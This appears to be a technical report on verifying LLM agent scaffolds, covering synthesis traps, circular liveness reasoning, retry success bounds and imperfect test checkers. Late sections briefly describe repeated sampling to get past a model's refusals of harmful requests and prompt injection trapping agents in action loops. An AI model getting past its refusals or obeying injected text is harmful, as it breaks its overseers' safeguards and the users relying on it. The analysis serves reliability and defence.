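Counting the two versions of the coffee maker and the fetching task separately gives six comparisons. The basic coffee maker tests only the encodings, because none of its capabilities can fail.

| Formulation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| System-Goal, no pending memory | executable controllers in all six comparisons, with both encodings |
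| System-Goal, pending memory | executable controllers wherever synthesis finished; the one-hot version of the fetching task with containers did not finish in ten hours |
| Fair-Outcome, no pending memory | no controller exists for the river puzzle or either fetching task |
| Fair-Outcome, pending memory | controllers exist, but those for both fetching tasks and the quadcopter contain traps |

Fair-Outcome without pending memory fails in the river puzzle and the fetching tasks because the supervisor has to log every failure before it retries, so the environment can fail every move without violating the assumption. The extended coffee maker avoids this problem because its supervisor can retry immediately. If it never stops trying, a is always true, and endless failure violates the assumption. The quadcopter avoids the problem because its goal also allows the flight to end in an abort.

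In the fetching task without containers, adding pending memory made a controller possible but let it abandon the task. In one example, the controller enters a cycle of three states, repeatedly trying to put an item down. It never again activates the capability that moves the robot, so the pending flag for moving stays true and the assumption stays false. No step leads out of the cycle, so the robot never finishes. That controller had twelve such traps. Conner and colleagues synthesized controllers for this task 44 times, using both encodings and 22 orders for declaring the variables, and every controller contained a trap. The synthesizer's memory use did not reveal the problem, since it was within 6% of the figure for the sound formulation.

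Conner and colleagues also tried to repair this by adding a liveness guarantee for each capability, GF(¬p ∨ a), which requires that infinitely often either nothing is pending or the supervisor is trying. The synthesizer produced the same controller, with the same trap, because a broken liveness assumption frees the controller from all its liveness guarantees, including the new one. A safety rule would still bind, such as "after a failure, the next step is either another attempt or an explicit abort". They leave that design for other work.

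System-Goal avoids the problem by requiring the supervisor to keep trying. The corresponding claim for the repair agent is "the agent merges a passing patch, or it sees infinitely many failed attempts". The original loop, without a budget, satisfies this with every model, so the proof needs no progress assumption. The loop therefore merges a patch if the model fails only finitely often. The scaffold that stops after one malformed reply violates the claim, because it sees one failure and never merges. If the model fails forever, the user still gets nothing. An agent with a budget needs a third permitted outcome, the explicit error.

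The flights tested System-Goal controllers without pending memory on a drone called PiHawk. In more than a dozen flights, the drone either completed its mission or, when the external tracking system lost its position, logged the failure, landed and disarmed. The flights are evidence that the failure branches work on real hardware, but they do not give a success rate because Conner and colleagues did not systematically count the outcomes for each configuration.

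### Checking the specification and the controller

A specification is well-separated, a term from Klein and Pnueli, if the controller cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions. We can test for this with an ordinary GR(1) solver by keeping the assumptions, deleting the controller's own rules, and replacing the controller's goal with GF false, which nothing can satisfy. If the controller can still win from a state that the environment can reach, it must be making an assumption false.

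The tools for *Spectra* (2019), a specification language for reactive systems, include this test. They can also compute a strategy that forces the violation and a minimal set of assumptions that makes it possible. The Spectra developers report that the problem is common in specifications.

For the repair agent, the pending version fails the test because the controller can win by calling once and then stopping if the reply is bad. Strong fairness passes because a model that returns a good patch whenever the scaffold asks always satisfies it. The test can detect only influences that the formal model includes. A scaffold that sent an empty prompt on every call would probably never get a good patch from a real model, so its own behavior would make the strong-fairness assumption false. The assumption would still pass the test, because the formal model allows a good patch after any prompt.

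The test can also raise false alarms. The fetching task assumes that the robot never carries two items. With the supervisor's rules deleted, nothing stops the supervisor from grabbing a second item, so the test reported that the supervisor could force a violation. When Conner and colleagues reworded the assumption to constrain the next state instead of the current one, this false alarm disappeared in all seven configurations they tried, and the synthesized controllers did not change. The two configurations that used Fair-Outcome with pending memory still failed the test because of the retry assumption, and their controllers still had traps.

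A specification can fail the test even if its controllers don't exploit the loophole. The river puzzle with Fair-Outcome and pending memory failed, yet its controllers had no traps. Conner and colleagues therefore built an auditor that examines each finished controller. It checks that every activation gets exactly one outcome and that no state is a dead end, then looks for a reachable cycle from which no path leads to the goal. This takes time linear in the size of the controller's diagram, and the longest audit in their main experiments took about 75 milliseconds. Every trap the auditor found was in a controller whose specification had failed the well-separation test. Whether this must always hold is an open question.

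For a task that ends, the auditor in effect checks AG EF *goal*. By van Glabbeek and Höfner's theorem, this is equivalent in a finite system to success under strong fairness to every transition. A controller can therefore pass and still, like the repair agent, run forever without reaching its goal. The auditor would reject the scaffold that waits forever after one failure, because no path leads from the waiting state to a merge. The method doesn't depend on synthesis, so it can also check a handwritten scaffold if someone can draw its state diagram.

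### Synthesis that keeps the assumption achievable

The requirement can also be built into synthesis. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) lists goals for a good controller beyond satisfying the implication. One is never to give up, so a controller that cannot meet its guarantees against every environment should still meet them when the environment allows. Another is to cooperate by allowing or helping the environment to satisfy the assumptions. The scaffold that stops after one malformed reply satisfies the implication but meets neither goal.

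*Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) arranges such goals in a hierarchy, with correctness ranked above helping the environment. If a guarantee can't hold against every environment, the controller must still leave some environment behavior under which it holds. The method synthesizes only the system, whereas the related "assume-guarantee synthesis" constructs both the system and the environment. Synthesizing only the system suits agents better, because the author of a scaffold usually can't redesign the language model.

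Conner and colleagues describe two other families of methods. "Kind" controllers avoid exploiting the loophole whenever such a controller exists. Non-conflicting synthesis requires that, at every point, some continuation still satisfies the assumptions. This applies the machine-closure condition from the discussion of fairness to the controller, and the waiting scaffold violates it as soon as its single call has failed. Their own pipeline enforces neither requirement and only reports the well-separation result and rejects controllers that fail the audit.

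### Two agents that wait for each other

One agent's environment may be another agent with its own assumptions. Suppose a planner promises to reply eventually if the worker eventually replies, and the worker makes the same promise about the planner. Each agent promises what the other assumes, but the two promises together don't guarantee that either agent will reply. If neither ever sends anything, both assumptions are false, so both agents have kept their promises.

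*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a minimal version with two variables, c and d, which both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. The first process guarantees that c eventually equals 1 if d eventually does, and the second guarantees that d eventually equals 1 if c eventually does, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

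The same two processes also satisfy a pair of circular safety promises: c is always 0 if d is always 0, and d is always 0 if c is always 0. Here we can correctly conclude that both variables stay at 0, and the same holds for any two processes that meet these specifications. Whichever process changed its variable first would break its guarantee before the other had broken the assumption. There is no such first moment when a process never replies, because a reply could still come at any time.

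The safety argument depends on how "if" is read. Suppose the planner promises never to send an unapproved plan if the worker never runs an unapproved command, and the worker promises the reverse. If the planner breaks its rule at step 5 and the worker breaks its own at step 6, both assumptions are false over the whole run, so both promises are true as plain implications. Abadi and Lamport used plain implications in earlier work, then replaced them with a stronger form in which the guarantee must hold for at least one step longer than the assumption. Under the stronger form, the planner violated its specification, because it broke its rule before the worker had done anything wrong. With safety assumptions in this form, two components can rely on each other, and separate proofs about each one yield a proof about the pair.

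### When circular liveness arguments are sound

Liveness promises sometimes have to depend on each other. In a processor with several execution units, an instruction in one unit may wait for a result from another, and a moment later the second unit may wait for the first. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, makes such circular arguments sound by induction over time. The proof of property P at time t may assume property Q only up to time t − 1, and vice versa. In any cycle of dependencies between properties, at least one dependency must have this delay.

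The rule distinguishes between two designs for the planner and worker. In the first, the planner sends its first plan without waiting, and each later plan waits for the worker's report on the previous one. Each report waits only for the plan it covers. The tenth plan therefore depends on the ninth report, which depends on the ninth plan, and so on back to the first plan, which depends on nothing. In the second design, the first plan and the first report wait for each other. At the start there is no earlier time at which to assume anything, so the proof would have to show that one agent replies unprompted. Neither does, so the proof correctly fails.

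McMillan applied the rule to Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order. One property was that a waiting instruction's inputs eventually arrive, and the other was that its result eventually comes out. The instruction that produces an input always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that needs it, which supplies the delay. The method reduced the proof for any number of registers and execution units to five checks, which together took 3.2 seconds on a computer of the time. The proof also needed fairness assumptions about the circuits that decide which request goes first. Similarly, with agents, ordering the promises removes the circle, but each plan still depends on a language model eventually writing a readable one.

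*TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate, prevents circular reliance between threads by giving each obligation a layer. A thread may rely on another thread's obligation only if it has a lower layer than every obligation the first thread might be holding. If "send the plan" is in layer 1 and "send the report" is in layer 2, the worker may wait for the plan while it owes a report, but the planner may not wait for the report while it owes a plan.

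Such rules can reject systems that work. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* found that several sound rules cannot prove some true statements about pairs of components, typically liveness statements. A failed proof is therefore a reason to look for a circular dependency, but does not prove that one exists. A timeout can remove a circular dependency. If the planner sends a default plan after sixty seconds of silence, its promise to reply no longer depends on the worker, and the worker can safely rely on it.

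## Assuming a minimum chance of success on each attempt

Fairness implies that the model will eventually produce a good patch, but it doesn't limit how many attempts that takes. Choosing between a budget of five calls and one of fifty requires a number, usually the model's success rate. If a model fixes a bug on half of its attempts, ten attempts should nearly always be enough. That reasoning is valid if the rate still applies after repeated failures, but published success rates rarely show whether it does.

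### A floor after every history

Suppose the model's replies are random, and let δ be a fixed number above zero. The assumption is:

- After any history the run can produce, if the scaffold makes another attempt, that attempt succeeds with probability at least δ.

For the repair agent, an attempt is one pass through the loop, and the history is everything that came before it, including the log.

The chance that k attempts all fail is a product. It is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. Each factor is an average over the histories in which every earlier attempt failed. After each such history the next attempt fails with probability at most 1 − δ, so the average is at most 1 − δ too. Therefore

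P(no success in k attempts) ≤ (1 − δ)ᵏ.

The expected number of attempts is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the chance that more than k attempts are needed. This sum is at most 1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …, which equals 1/δ.

| δ | Expected attempts, at most | Attempts that bring the failure chance to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 688 |

The proof does not require the attempts to be independent. If a model succeeds 80% of the time after a clear test failure and 50% of the time otherwise, its attempts depend on each other, but the bound still holds with δ = 0.5.

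Without a minimum, a positive chance on every attempt does not guarantee eventual success. Suppose the attempts are independent but the model gets worse, so that attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n + 1)², which is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. The chance that all of them fail is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which converges to 1/2, so half of all runs never succeed.

Under this assumption, the model can still act as an adversary, adapting to the log and choosing its bad replies in any way, as long as each reply has at least a δ chance of being good. The endless run of malformed replies remains possible but has probability zero. With a budget of k calls, the repair agent stops whatever the model does, and if the assumption holds, it merges a passing patch with probability at least 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. If the assumption doesn't hold, the agent still stops and obeys the merge rule, but this bound is no longer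 guaranteed.

A scaffold cannot make this assumption false by giving up, as the robot supervisors did with theirs, because the assumption only concerns attempts that the scaffold makes. If a scaffold stops after one malformed reply, the assumption only guarantees that it succeeds with probability at least δ. The assumption is also easier to monitor than fairness. It cannot be refuted outright by a finite log, but if δ were 0.5, ten failures in a row would happen in fewer than one in a thousand tasks, so a monitor can raise an alarm after such a run with a known false alarm rate.

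Some analyses of retries state the condition on histories explicitly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) studies a reasoning process that retries each step until a check accepts the result, and ends the task after R rejections at one step. It assumes that the chance of rejection is at most ρ after every correct history and that a rejected attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chances, so the chance of R rejections at a step is at most ρᴿ. The second assumption is plausible if the scaffold drops failed attempts from the prompt, but the repair agent keeps them in its log.

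### Four stages and the 4/δ theorem

Many tasks need several successes. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Sun and colleagues (2025) analyze a pipeline in which a language model writes code and a formal verifier checks it. The four stages are generating the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and having a solver prove the result correct. Each step is one attempt at the current stage. With probability δ the process moves to the next stage, and otherwise it tries the same stage again. It never moves back, and the program is verified after the fourth stage.

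This is a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The time spent in one stage is 1/δ steps on average, so the four stages take 4/δ on average, or eight steps if δ is 0.5. Dantas and colleagues also prove that the process finishes with probability 1 for any δ above zero. Both results are correct for this chain. (An earlier passage of the paper gives the expected time as 4/δ − 3, which would be five steps for δ = 0.5 and contradicts the theorem.)

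The theorem's third claim is wrong. It states that the chance of being unfinished after k steps is at most α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α does not depend on k. The calculation that refutes it is not in the paper, but it needs only the chain's definition. The process is unfinished after k steps exactly when fewer than four of the k tries have succeeded. For δ = 0.5 and k = 10, every sequence of ten outcomes has probability 1/1024. Of these sequences, 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 have zero, one, two or three successes, so the chance of being unfinished is 176/1024, or about 17%.

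The printed bound uses α, which the paper defines as the norm (a measure of size) of the matrix (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q holds the probabilities of moving among the four unfinished stages. Every entry of this inverse on or above the diagonal is 1/δ, so the largest row sum is 4/δ = 8. The other common norms are no larger, so the bound is at most 8/1024, or 0.8%, which is about a twentieth of the true value.

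The proof treats the size of Qᵏ as at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is the chance of no successes in k steps. But a run that is unfinished after k steps can also have had one, two or three successes, at any of those steps. The number of such sequences grows with k, so no constant α makes the bound hold. The paper's simulations also contradict the bound. For δ = 0.5, it implies that 99% of runs finish within ten steps, but the simulations and the exact formula both give 17 steps.

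This matters because Dantas and colleagues recommend the bound for setting timeouts. An engineer who followed that advice and stopped the pipeline after ten steps would expect to cut off fewer than one run in a hundred before it finished, but would cut off one in six. The exact count is no harder to compute, and it doesn't require the tries to be independent either. Suppose each try draws a random number between 0 and 1, independently of the other draws, and succeeds if the number is below the current chance of success. If that chance is always at least δ, every number below δ is a success. The pipeline is therefore at least as fast as a series of independent tries with success rate δ.

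Dantas and colleagues tested the theorem with 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. Each trial summed four random waiting times drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes. The trials took about a tenth of a second of computing time in total, and none involved a language model. The averages came out near 4/δ, which confirms that the sums were computed correctly, and a 100% success rate was practically certain in advance. The paper leaves to future work whether the chain describes a real model and whether δ drifts as the log grows.

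The formula also assumes that the pipeline never returns to an earlier stage. The agent that needed a good patch and then a good test, and started over after a bad test, takes 1/δ + 1/δ² calls on average if each reply is good with probability δ. For δ = 0.5 that is six calls, compared with four for two stages without restarts. Restarts add far more calls as the chain grows. The scaffold that required a thousand good replies in a row passed the fairness check, but with a model whose replies are good 99% of the time, it would need about 2.3 million calls on average.

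A budget for several stages can also be divided badly. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) gives the chance of completing k steps with r tries at each as [1 − (1 − δ)ʳ]ᵏ, and notes that spreading a fixed total evenly over more steps leaves fewer tries for each. With δ = 0.5 and 50 tries, ten stages with five tries each finish 73% of the time, while 25 stages with two tries each finish less than once in a thousand runs. Much of the loss comes from the even split, since ten stages that share a pool of 50 tries fail only when fewer than ten tries succeed, which happens about three times in a million.

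### One success rate for many tasks

To show that δ is realistic, Dantas and colleagues list published success rates, from 0.36 for one model's loop invariants to 0.88 for a system that writes hardware assertions. Baldur, which writes whole proofs, has a rate of 0.479. These rates are averages over a benchmark, so Baldur's could mean that it has a 47.9% chance of proving each theorem, or that it always proves 47.9% of them and never proves the rest. Retrying would soon prove every theorem in the first case but no more of them in the second.

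Suppose that a repair agent has δ = 0.5 on 90% of the bugs it receives and can never fix the other 10%, so δ = 0 for those. The pooled success rate is 0.45. The table compares the share of bugs still unfixed after k attempts with the share that the pooled rate predicts.

| Attempts | Predicted from the pooled rate, 0.55ᵏ | Actual share unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 12.8% |
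| 10 | 0.25% | 10.1% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

The pooled rate implies about six failures per million bugs after 20 attempts, but the actual number is 100,000. More attempts cannot bring the failure rate below 10%.

In this example, the attempts at any one bug are independent and have a constant chance of success. But the kind of bug is unknown, and each failure makes it more likely to be an impossible one. The first attempt has a 45% chance of success. After five failures, 78% of the remaining bugs are impossible, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds has fallen to 11%. After ten failures it is 0.4%. The assumption has to hold "after any history", including the run of failures that keeps a retry loop going. The minimum for a whole workload therefore has to be the success rate of its hardest task, which here is zero.

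*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over problems, as one minus the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is each problem's own success rate. Because (1 − p)ᵏ is convex in p, its average is never smaller than its value at the average p, so differences in difficulty can only make retrying less effective than the pooled rate suggests.

The effect does not require impossible tasks. If the success rates of a collection of tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, almost every task has a positive rate, and the pooled rate is 0.5. The share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 4.8% after 20 attempts. If every task had a success rate of 0.5, the share would be about one in a million. Reducing the share to 0.1% takes 999 attempts, compared with ten if every task had the pooled rate.

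### What repeated attempts have shown

Researchers first measured this at scale by sampling many independent answers to the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, now an old model, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that the repositories' own tests check automatically. One attempt, meaning one whole agent session, solved 15.9% of the issues. With 250 attempts per issue, the model solved 56% at least once. If each attempt had at least a 15.9% chance of success on every issue, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but 44% remained unsolved.

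Brown and colleagues also observe that a model which gives every possible text some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. In that sense δ is always positive, but it may be too small to matter. Models from the Pythia family solved none of the CodeContests competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. This result is consistent with a success rate of zero or of one in ten thousand, and a user limited to fifty attempts would almost certainly fail in either case.

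Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the slow improvement in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. In data from Brown and colleagues on 128 mathematics problems, the chance of failing each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts k, as the floor argument predicts. Averaged over problems, it fell only as a power law, roughly k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. They prove that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the distribution of success rates across problems has enough weight near zero, meaning that its density behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ for small success rates p. In the evenly spread example, b = 1.

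The same pattern appeared when the "problems" were harmful requests and each attempt tried to get past a model's refusal. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, for which the average chance that every attempt failed fell faster than any power law. All 159 requests eventually succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so no group of requests with near-zero success rates slowed the decline. Some collections of tasks therefore do seem to have a useful minimum success rate. But a sample can't measure rates much smaller than one over the number of attempts, and those rates determine how the curve ends.

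Retries inside an agent differ from these experiments, because the failed attempt usually stays in the prompt. In Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, a single-author preprint, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and every attempt after a failure succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹].

Yang fits this to figures that the company Verdent published for its coding agent, which solved 76.1% of issues in one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. The fit gives p₁ = 0.113. He also reports results for two agents, USEagent and OpenHands, that started each attempt afresh. The table compares these figures with those of Brown and colleagues. The prediction column shows the result expected if every attempt at every task succeeded at the first-attempt rate.

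| Agent or model | Attempts | Solved on the first attempt | Predicted | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 15.9% | 58% | 29.6% | Brown and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 100% | 56% | Brown and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 86% | 7.1% | Brown and colleagues |
| USEagent | 5 | 33.2% | 86.7% | 49.5% | Yang |
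| OpenHands | 5 | 26.8% | 79.0% | 44.1% | Yang |
| Verdent, same context | 3 | 76.1% | 98.6% | 81.2% | Yang |

Yang attributes the Verdent gap to the contaminated prompt and the other two gaps to differences in task difficulty. The Verdent data cannot support that distinction. His formula has two free parameters and he fits it to two numbers, so the close match he reports (an error below 0.001) is guaranteed. Differences in difficulty alone would fit equally well. If the agent solves each of 81.2% of the issues with probability 0.937 per attempt and never solves the rest, it also solves 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three.

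If old failures spoil the prompt, the scaffold should clear its log before retrying, which Yang calculates would solve 21% more issues in three attempts. If the remaining issues are too hard, clearing the log won't help and the scaffold should stop early. Running ten attempts per issue would distinguish the two explanations, since about 92% of issues should be solved if old failures are the cause and 81% if issues vary in difficulty. The 21% estimate may be too high, because USEagent and OpenHands started each attempt with a clean prompt and still fell far short of the prediction.

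Studies of newer agents also find that failures cluster by task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, ran GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each task. On 48 tasks labeled "go", GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on all three attempts for 31% of the tasks and on at least one attempt for 54%. If every task had the same success rate and the attempts were independent, the 31% figure would imply a 68% chance of success per attempt, and the agent would have succeeded at least once on 97% of the tasks. On 18 tasks labeled "divert", neither agent succeeded on any attempt.

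Mixed difficulty therefore makes an agent look more consistent than a pooled rate suggests, while making retries less useful. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that if runs are independent, the probability of k successes in a row is the single-run success rate raised to the power k, but that dependence between runs often breaks this rule. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) offers a more helpful measure for choosing a budget than either average. It runs each task n times and records whether the agent solves it always, sometimes or never. Retries can help only with the tasks solved sometimes, and a δ estimated from those tasks gives no information about the tasks never solved. Even "never" means only never in n runs. With three runs, a task whose true success rate is 0.3 is recorded as never solved about a third of the time.

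### Agents that repeat themselves

Within a single attempt, an agent can also get stuck by repeating an action that has already failed to help. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a tool call that the agent has made before and that returns the same result again. On CodeGym, a benchmark whose tasks take many tool calls, the small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it kept its full history. It looped in 57.3% of runs when the scaffold summarized the history every time it exceeded 4,096 tokens, and in 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

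Summaries are at least part of the reason models repeat calls. For 300 histories, Chen and colleagues compared the model's next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Any stated minimum chance of success δ should therefore specify how the scaffold summarizes, because a rate measured on short runs may not hold after the first summary.

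Runs with loops fail more often. Across six Qwen3 and Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the failure rates were 48% and 12%. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.69 between how often trials contained loops and how often they succeeded. Neither result shows that loops cause failures, because agents may loop on tasks they would have failed anyway.

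Two interventions help to show whether loops cause failures. A blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result left Qwen3-8B's success rate almost unchanged, at 25.3% against 25.1% without it, and in about 70% of tasks the model still proposed calls it had already made. Chen and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the first different action it had later taken in the same run over the repeated call. That cut the loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15 to under 5, but success rose only to 25.9%. Most of this model's loops therefore seem to have happened because it could not do the task. With Qwen3-32B the same training raised success from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops probably caused some of the larger model's failures.

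The assumption can fail even when the model isn't weak. *Language-Based Agent Control* treats the model as a function that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the scaffold also repeats the same prompt, a failed attempt will fail every time, and the chance of success on each attempt is either 0 or 1. A minimum chance strictly between 0 and 1 requires randomness or a prompt that changes in a useful way.

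### Asking the model in every state

One can query the model directly instead of assuming a minimum chance of success. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that does this for small decision problems. The user supplies a formal description of the environment, including its random events, and a template that turns each state into a prompt. Starting from the initial state, the tool sends the prompt for each state, parses the reply into an action, and adds every state that could follow, until no new states appear. The result is a Markov chain with no free choices left, and Storm, a program for checking probabilistic systems, computes the exact probability of reaching a given state.

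The experiments tested five small open models on three tasks. In Frozen Lake, an agent tries to cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice between opposite corners without falling into a hole. Four of the models fell in with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional controller trained on the task. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in. But it never reached the goal either, because its chain had only four states and any route across the grid passes through at least seven cells. A policy that always answers "up" from the top row would produce exactly the four states and ten transitions in the results. Detecting such a policy requires also using Storm to compute the probability of reaching the goal.

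For a scaffold like the repair agent, the method would replace δ with a computed chance of success, and the result would be exact for the model and prompts tested. Its limits are severe, though:

- The model must be memoryless, which means that it sees only the current state. A log that grows with every attempt creates a new state each time, and the construction never ends.
- Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each prompt has one answer. Their software interface did not reveal the probabilities of the model's next words, so the tool cannot yet analyze a model that samples its replies.
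- Each state costs a model call. The largest chain they completed had 691 states, and one reasoning model took over four hours on a grid with 17. On a simulated stock market it exceeded the limit of five hours.
- The result holds for one version of one model and has to be computed again after an upgrade.

Sampling each state many times would get around the fixed seeds but bring back the problem of rare successes. If 300 samples from a state all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate there is below about 1%.

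### Input chosen by an attacker

The analysis so far has taken the tasks as given. If an attacker can write part of the input, the minimum chance of success must hold for whatever input they choose. A success rate measured on ordinary tasks does not bound the success rate on that input.

The simplest attack makes the task impossible without deceiving the model. An attacker who can file a bug report may describe two contradictory requirements, and one who can edit the test suite may add a test that always fails. No patch can then pass, so δ is zero for every model, however capable or resistant to manipulation.

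Prompt injection, such as the hidden instruction to answer every request with a poem, lowers the minimum chance of success by changing the model's behavior. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites earlier work in which injected text trapped agents in infinite action loops with a success rate of over 80%. Suppose an injection permanently trapped 80% of runs and left the rest with δ = 0.5. After ten attempts, about 80% of runs would still be unfinished, because the trapped runs, like impossible tasks, would never finish. Clearing the log helps if the instruction is only in the log, but not if it is in a file that the agent has to read again.

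Retrying also gives an attacker more chances. If the injected text has a 1% chance of taking effect on each call, it has an 87% chance of taking effect at least once over 200 calls. A large budget therefore helps an attacker for the same reason it helps with an honest task, as repeated attempts to get past refusals showed with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

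## The test that decides whether a task is complete

So far, this report has treated a task as complete when the tests pass. But the person who reported the bug wants a correct patch, one that fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. The scaffold cannot observe correctness directly, so it relies on a checker, the test, validator or reviewer that decides whether an output counts as completing the task. Every earlier result about when the agent merges a patch therefore describes when the checker accepts one.

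Let *correct* be true in the states where the current patch is correct. The success that the user wants then splits into two claims:

- Sound acceptance, G(*merged* → *correct*): the scaffold never merges an incorrect patch.
- Eventual acceptance, F *merged*: the scaffold eventually merges some patch.

Sound acceptance, the property that the scaffold merges only correct patches, is a safety property because an incorrect merge violates it at a definite point. The scaffold merges a patch only if it passes the tests, so the property holds whatever the model returns, provided that every patch the checker accepts is correct. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) calls this condition on the checker soundness.

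Progress assumptions help prove only that the checker eventually accepts an attempt. Machine-closed fairness assumptions do not affect safety properties, so they cannot make up for an unsound checker. Assuming that each attempt has at least a probability δ of being correct does not help either, because an incorrect patch that passes the tests may arrive before a correct one.

### Retrying with an exact checker

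If the checker accepts every correct output and no others, retrying carries no risk of a wrong result. Lu demonstrates this on small programs built from AND, OR and XOR gates, using ordinary search procedures in place of a language model. One procedure submits candidate programs to the checker in a fixed order. The other uses each rejection to learn an input that the candidate got wrong, and skips every later candidate that also gets it wrong.

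Both procedures stop at the same program, because a candidate is skipped only if it is wrong on some input. For programs with eight inputs, the procedure with feedback needed 10.42 checks on average and the other needed 1,094. Feedback led the checker to accept a program sooner but didn't change which programs it could accept.

Lu's checker is exact because it runs each candidate on all 256 possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so a test suite can try only a tiny fraction of them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) pointed out that although an agent can in principle keep generating solutions until one is correct, unit tests and language-model judges also accept some incorrect ones.

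### Retrying with an imperfect checker

Suppose each attempt produces a correct patch with probability δ, and the checker accepts a correct patch with probability τ and an incorrect one with probability f. The probability that a patch is correct and accepted is then δτ, and the probability that it is incorrect and accepted is (1 − δ)f. The checker therefore accepts a patch with total probability s = δτ + (1 − δ)f.

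If the attempts are independent and the rates stay the same, the chance that attempt k is the first acceptance and is wrong is (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − δ)f. Adding this up over N attempts gives

P(wrong acceptance within N attempts) = [(1 − δ)f / s] × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the matching formula for correct acceptances, which has δτ in place of (1 − δ)f. The table uses δ = 0.1, f = 0.02 and a checker that accepts every correct patch, so τ = 1.

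| Attempts allowed | Correct patch accepted | Incorrect patch accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.8% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 39.5% | 7.1% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 60.6% | 10.9% | 28.5% |
| 20 | 77.9% | 14.0% | 8.1% |
| No limit | 84.7% | 15.3% | 0% |

With one attempt, 1.8% of tasks end in a wrong acceptance, and with unlimited attempts 15.3% do. The share of accepted patches that are wrong is 15.3% in every row, so retrying increases wrong acceptances only because more tasks end with an accepted patch. Whether retrying is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong merge is than a report of failure.

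*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that an accepted patch's odds of being correct equal the odds before the check, δ/(1 − δ), multiplied by τ/f, the ratio of the checker's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect patches. Here that gives 1/9 × 50, or about 5.6 to 1. If a stricter checker rejects half of the correct and half of the incorrect patches it used to accept, the odds stay the same and the agent takes longer. With unlimited retries, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.11% to bring wrong acceptances below 1%.

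On harder tasks, a larger share of accepted patches are wrong. If δ is 0.01, two thirds of them are. If the agent cannot fix the bug at all, every accepted patch is wrong, and the probability that at least one is accepted in 50 attempts is 64%.

A step budget therefore also protects against wrong results. In the earlier mix of bugs, δ is 0.5 for 90% of them and zero for the rest. If f is again 2%, unlimited retries end in a correct merge for 88.2% of bugs and a wrong merge for 11.8%. Ten attempts also give 88.2% correct merges, but only 3.6% wrong ones, and the scaffold reports the rest as unresolved. Attempts after the tenth go almost entirely to bugs the agent can't fix, where they can only produce wrong merges.

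### Adding more checks

The value of f depends on which incorrect outputs the model produces as well as on the checker, so checking twice won't necessarily lower it. Iyengar confirms on three coding benchmarks that tests tend to accept more of the incorrect programs written by more capable models. Anyone who upgrades the model therefore can't assume that the f measured with the old one still holds.

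Repeating a check helps less than it would if the results were independent, because a wrong answer that passes once is more likely to pass again. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example where half the candidate answers are correct, each check passes 30% of the incorrect ones, and two verdicts on the same incorrect answer have a correlation of 0.3. Among answers that pass ten checks, 1.8% are wrong, compared with about 0.0006% if the checks were independent.

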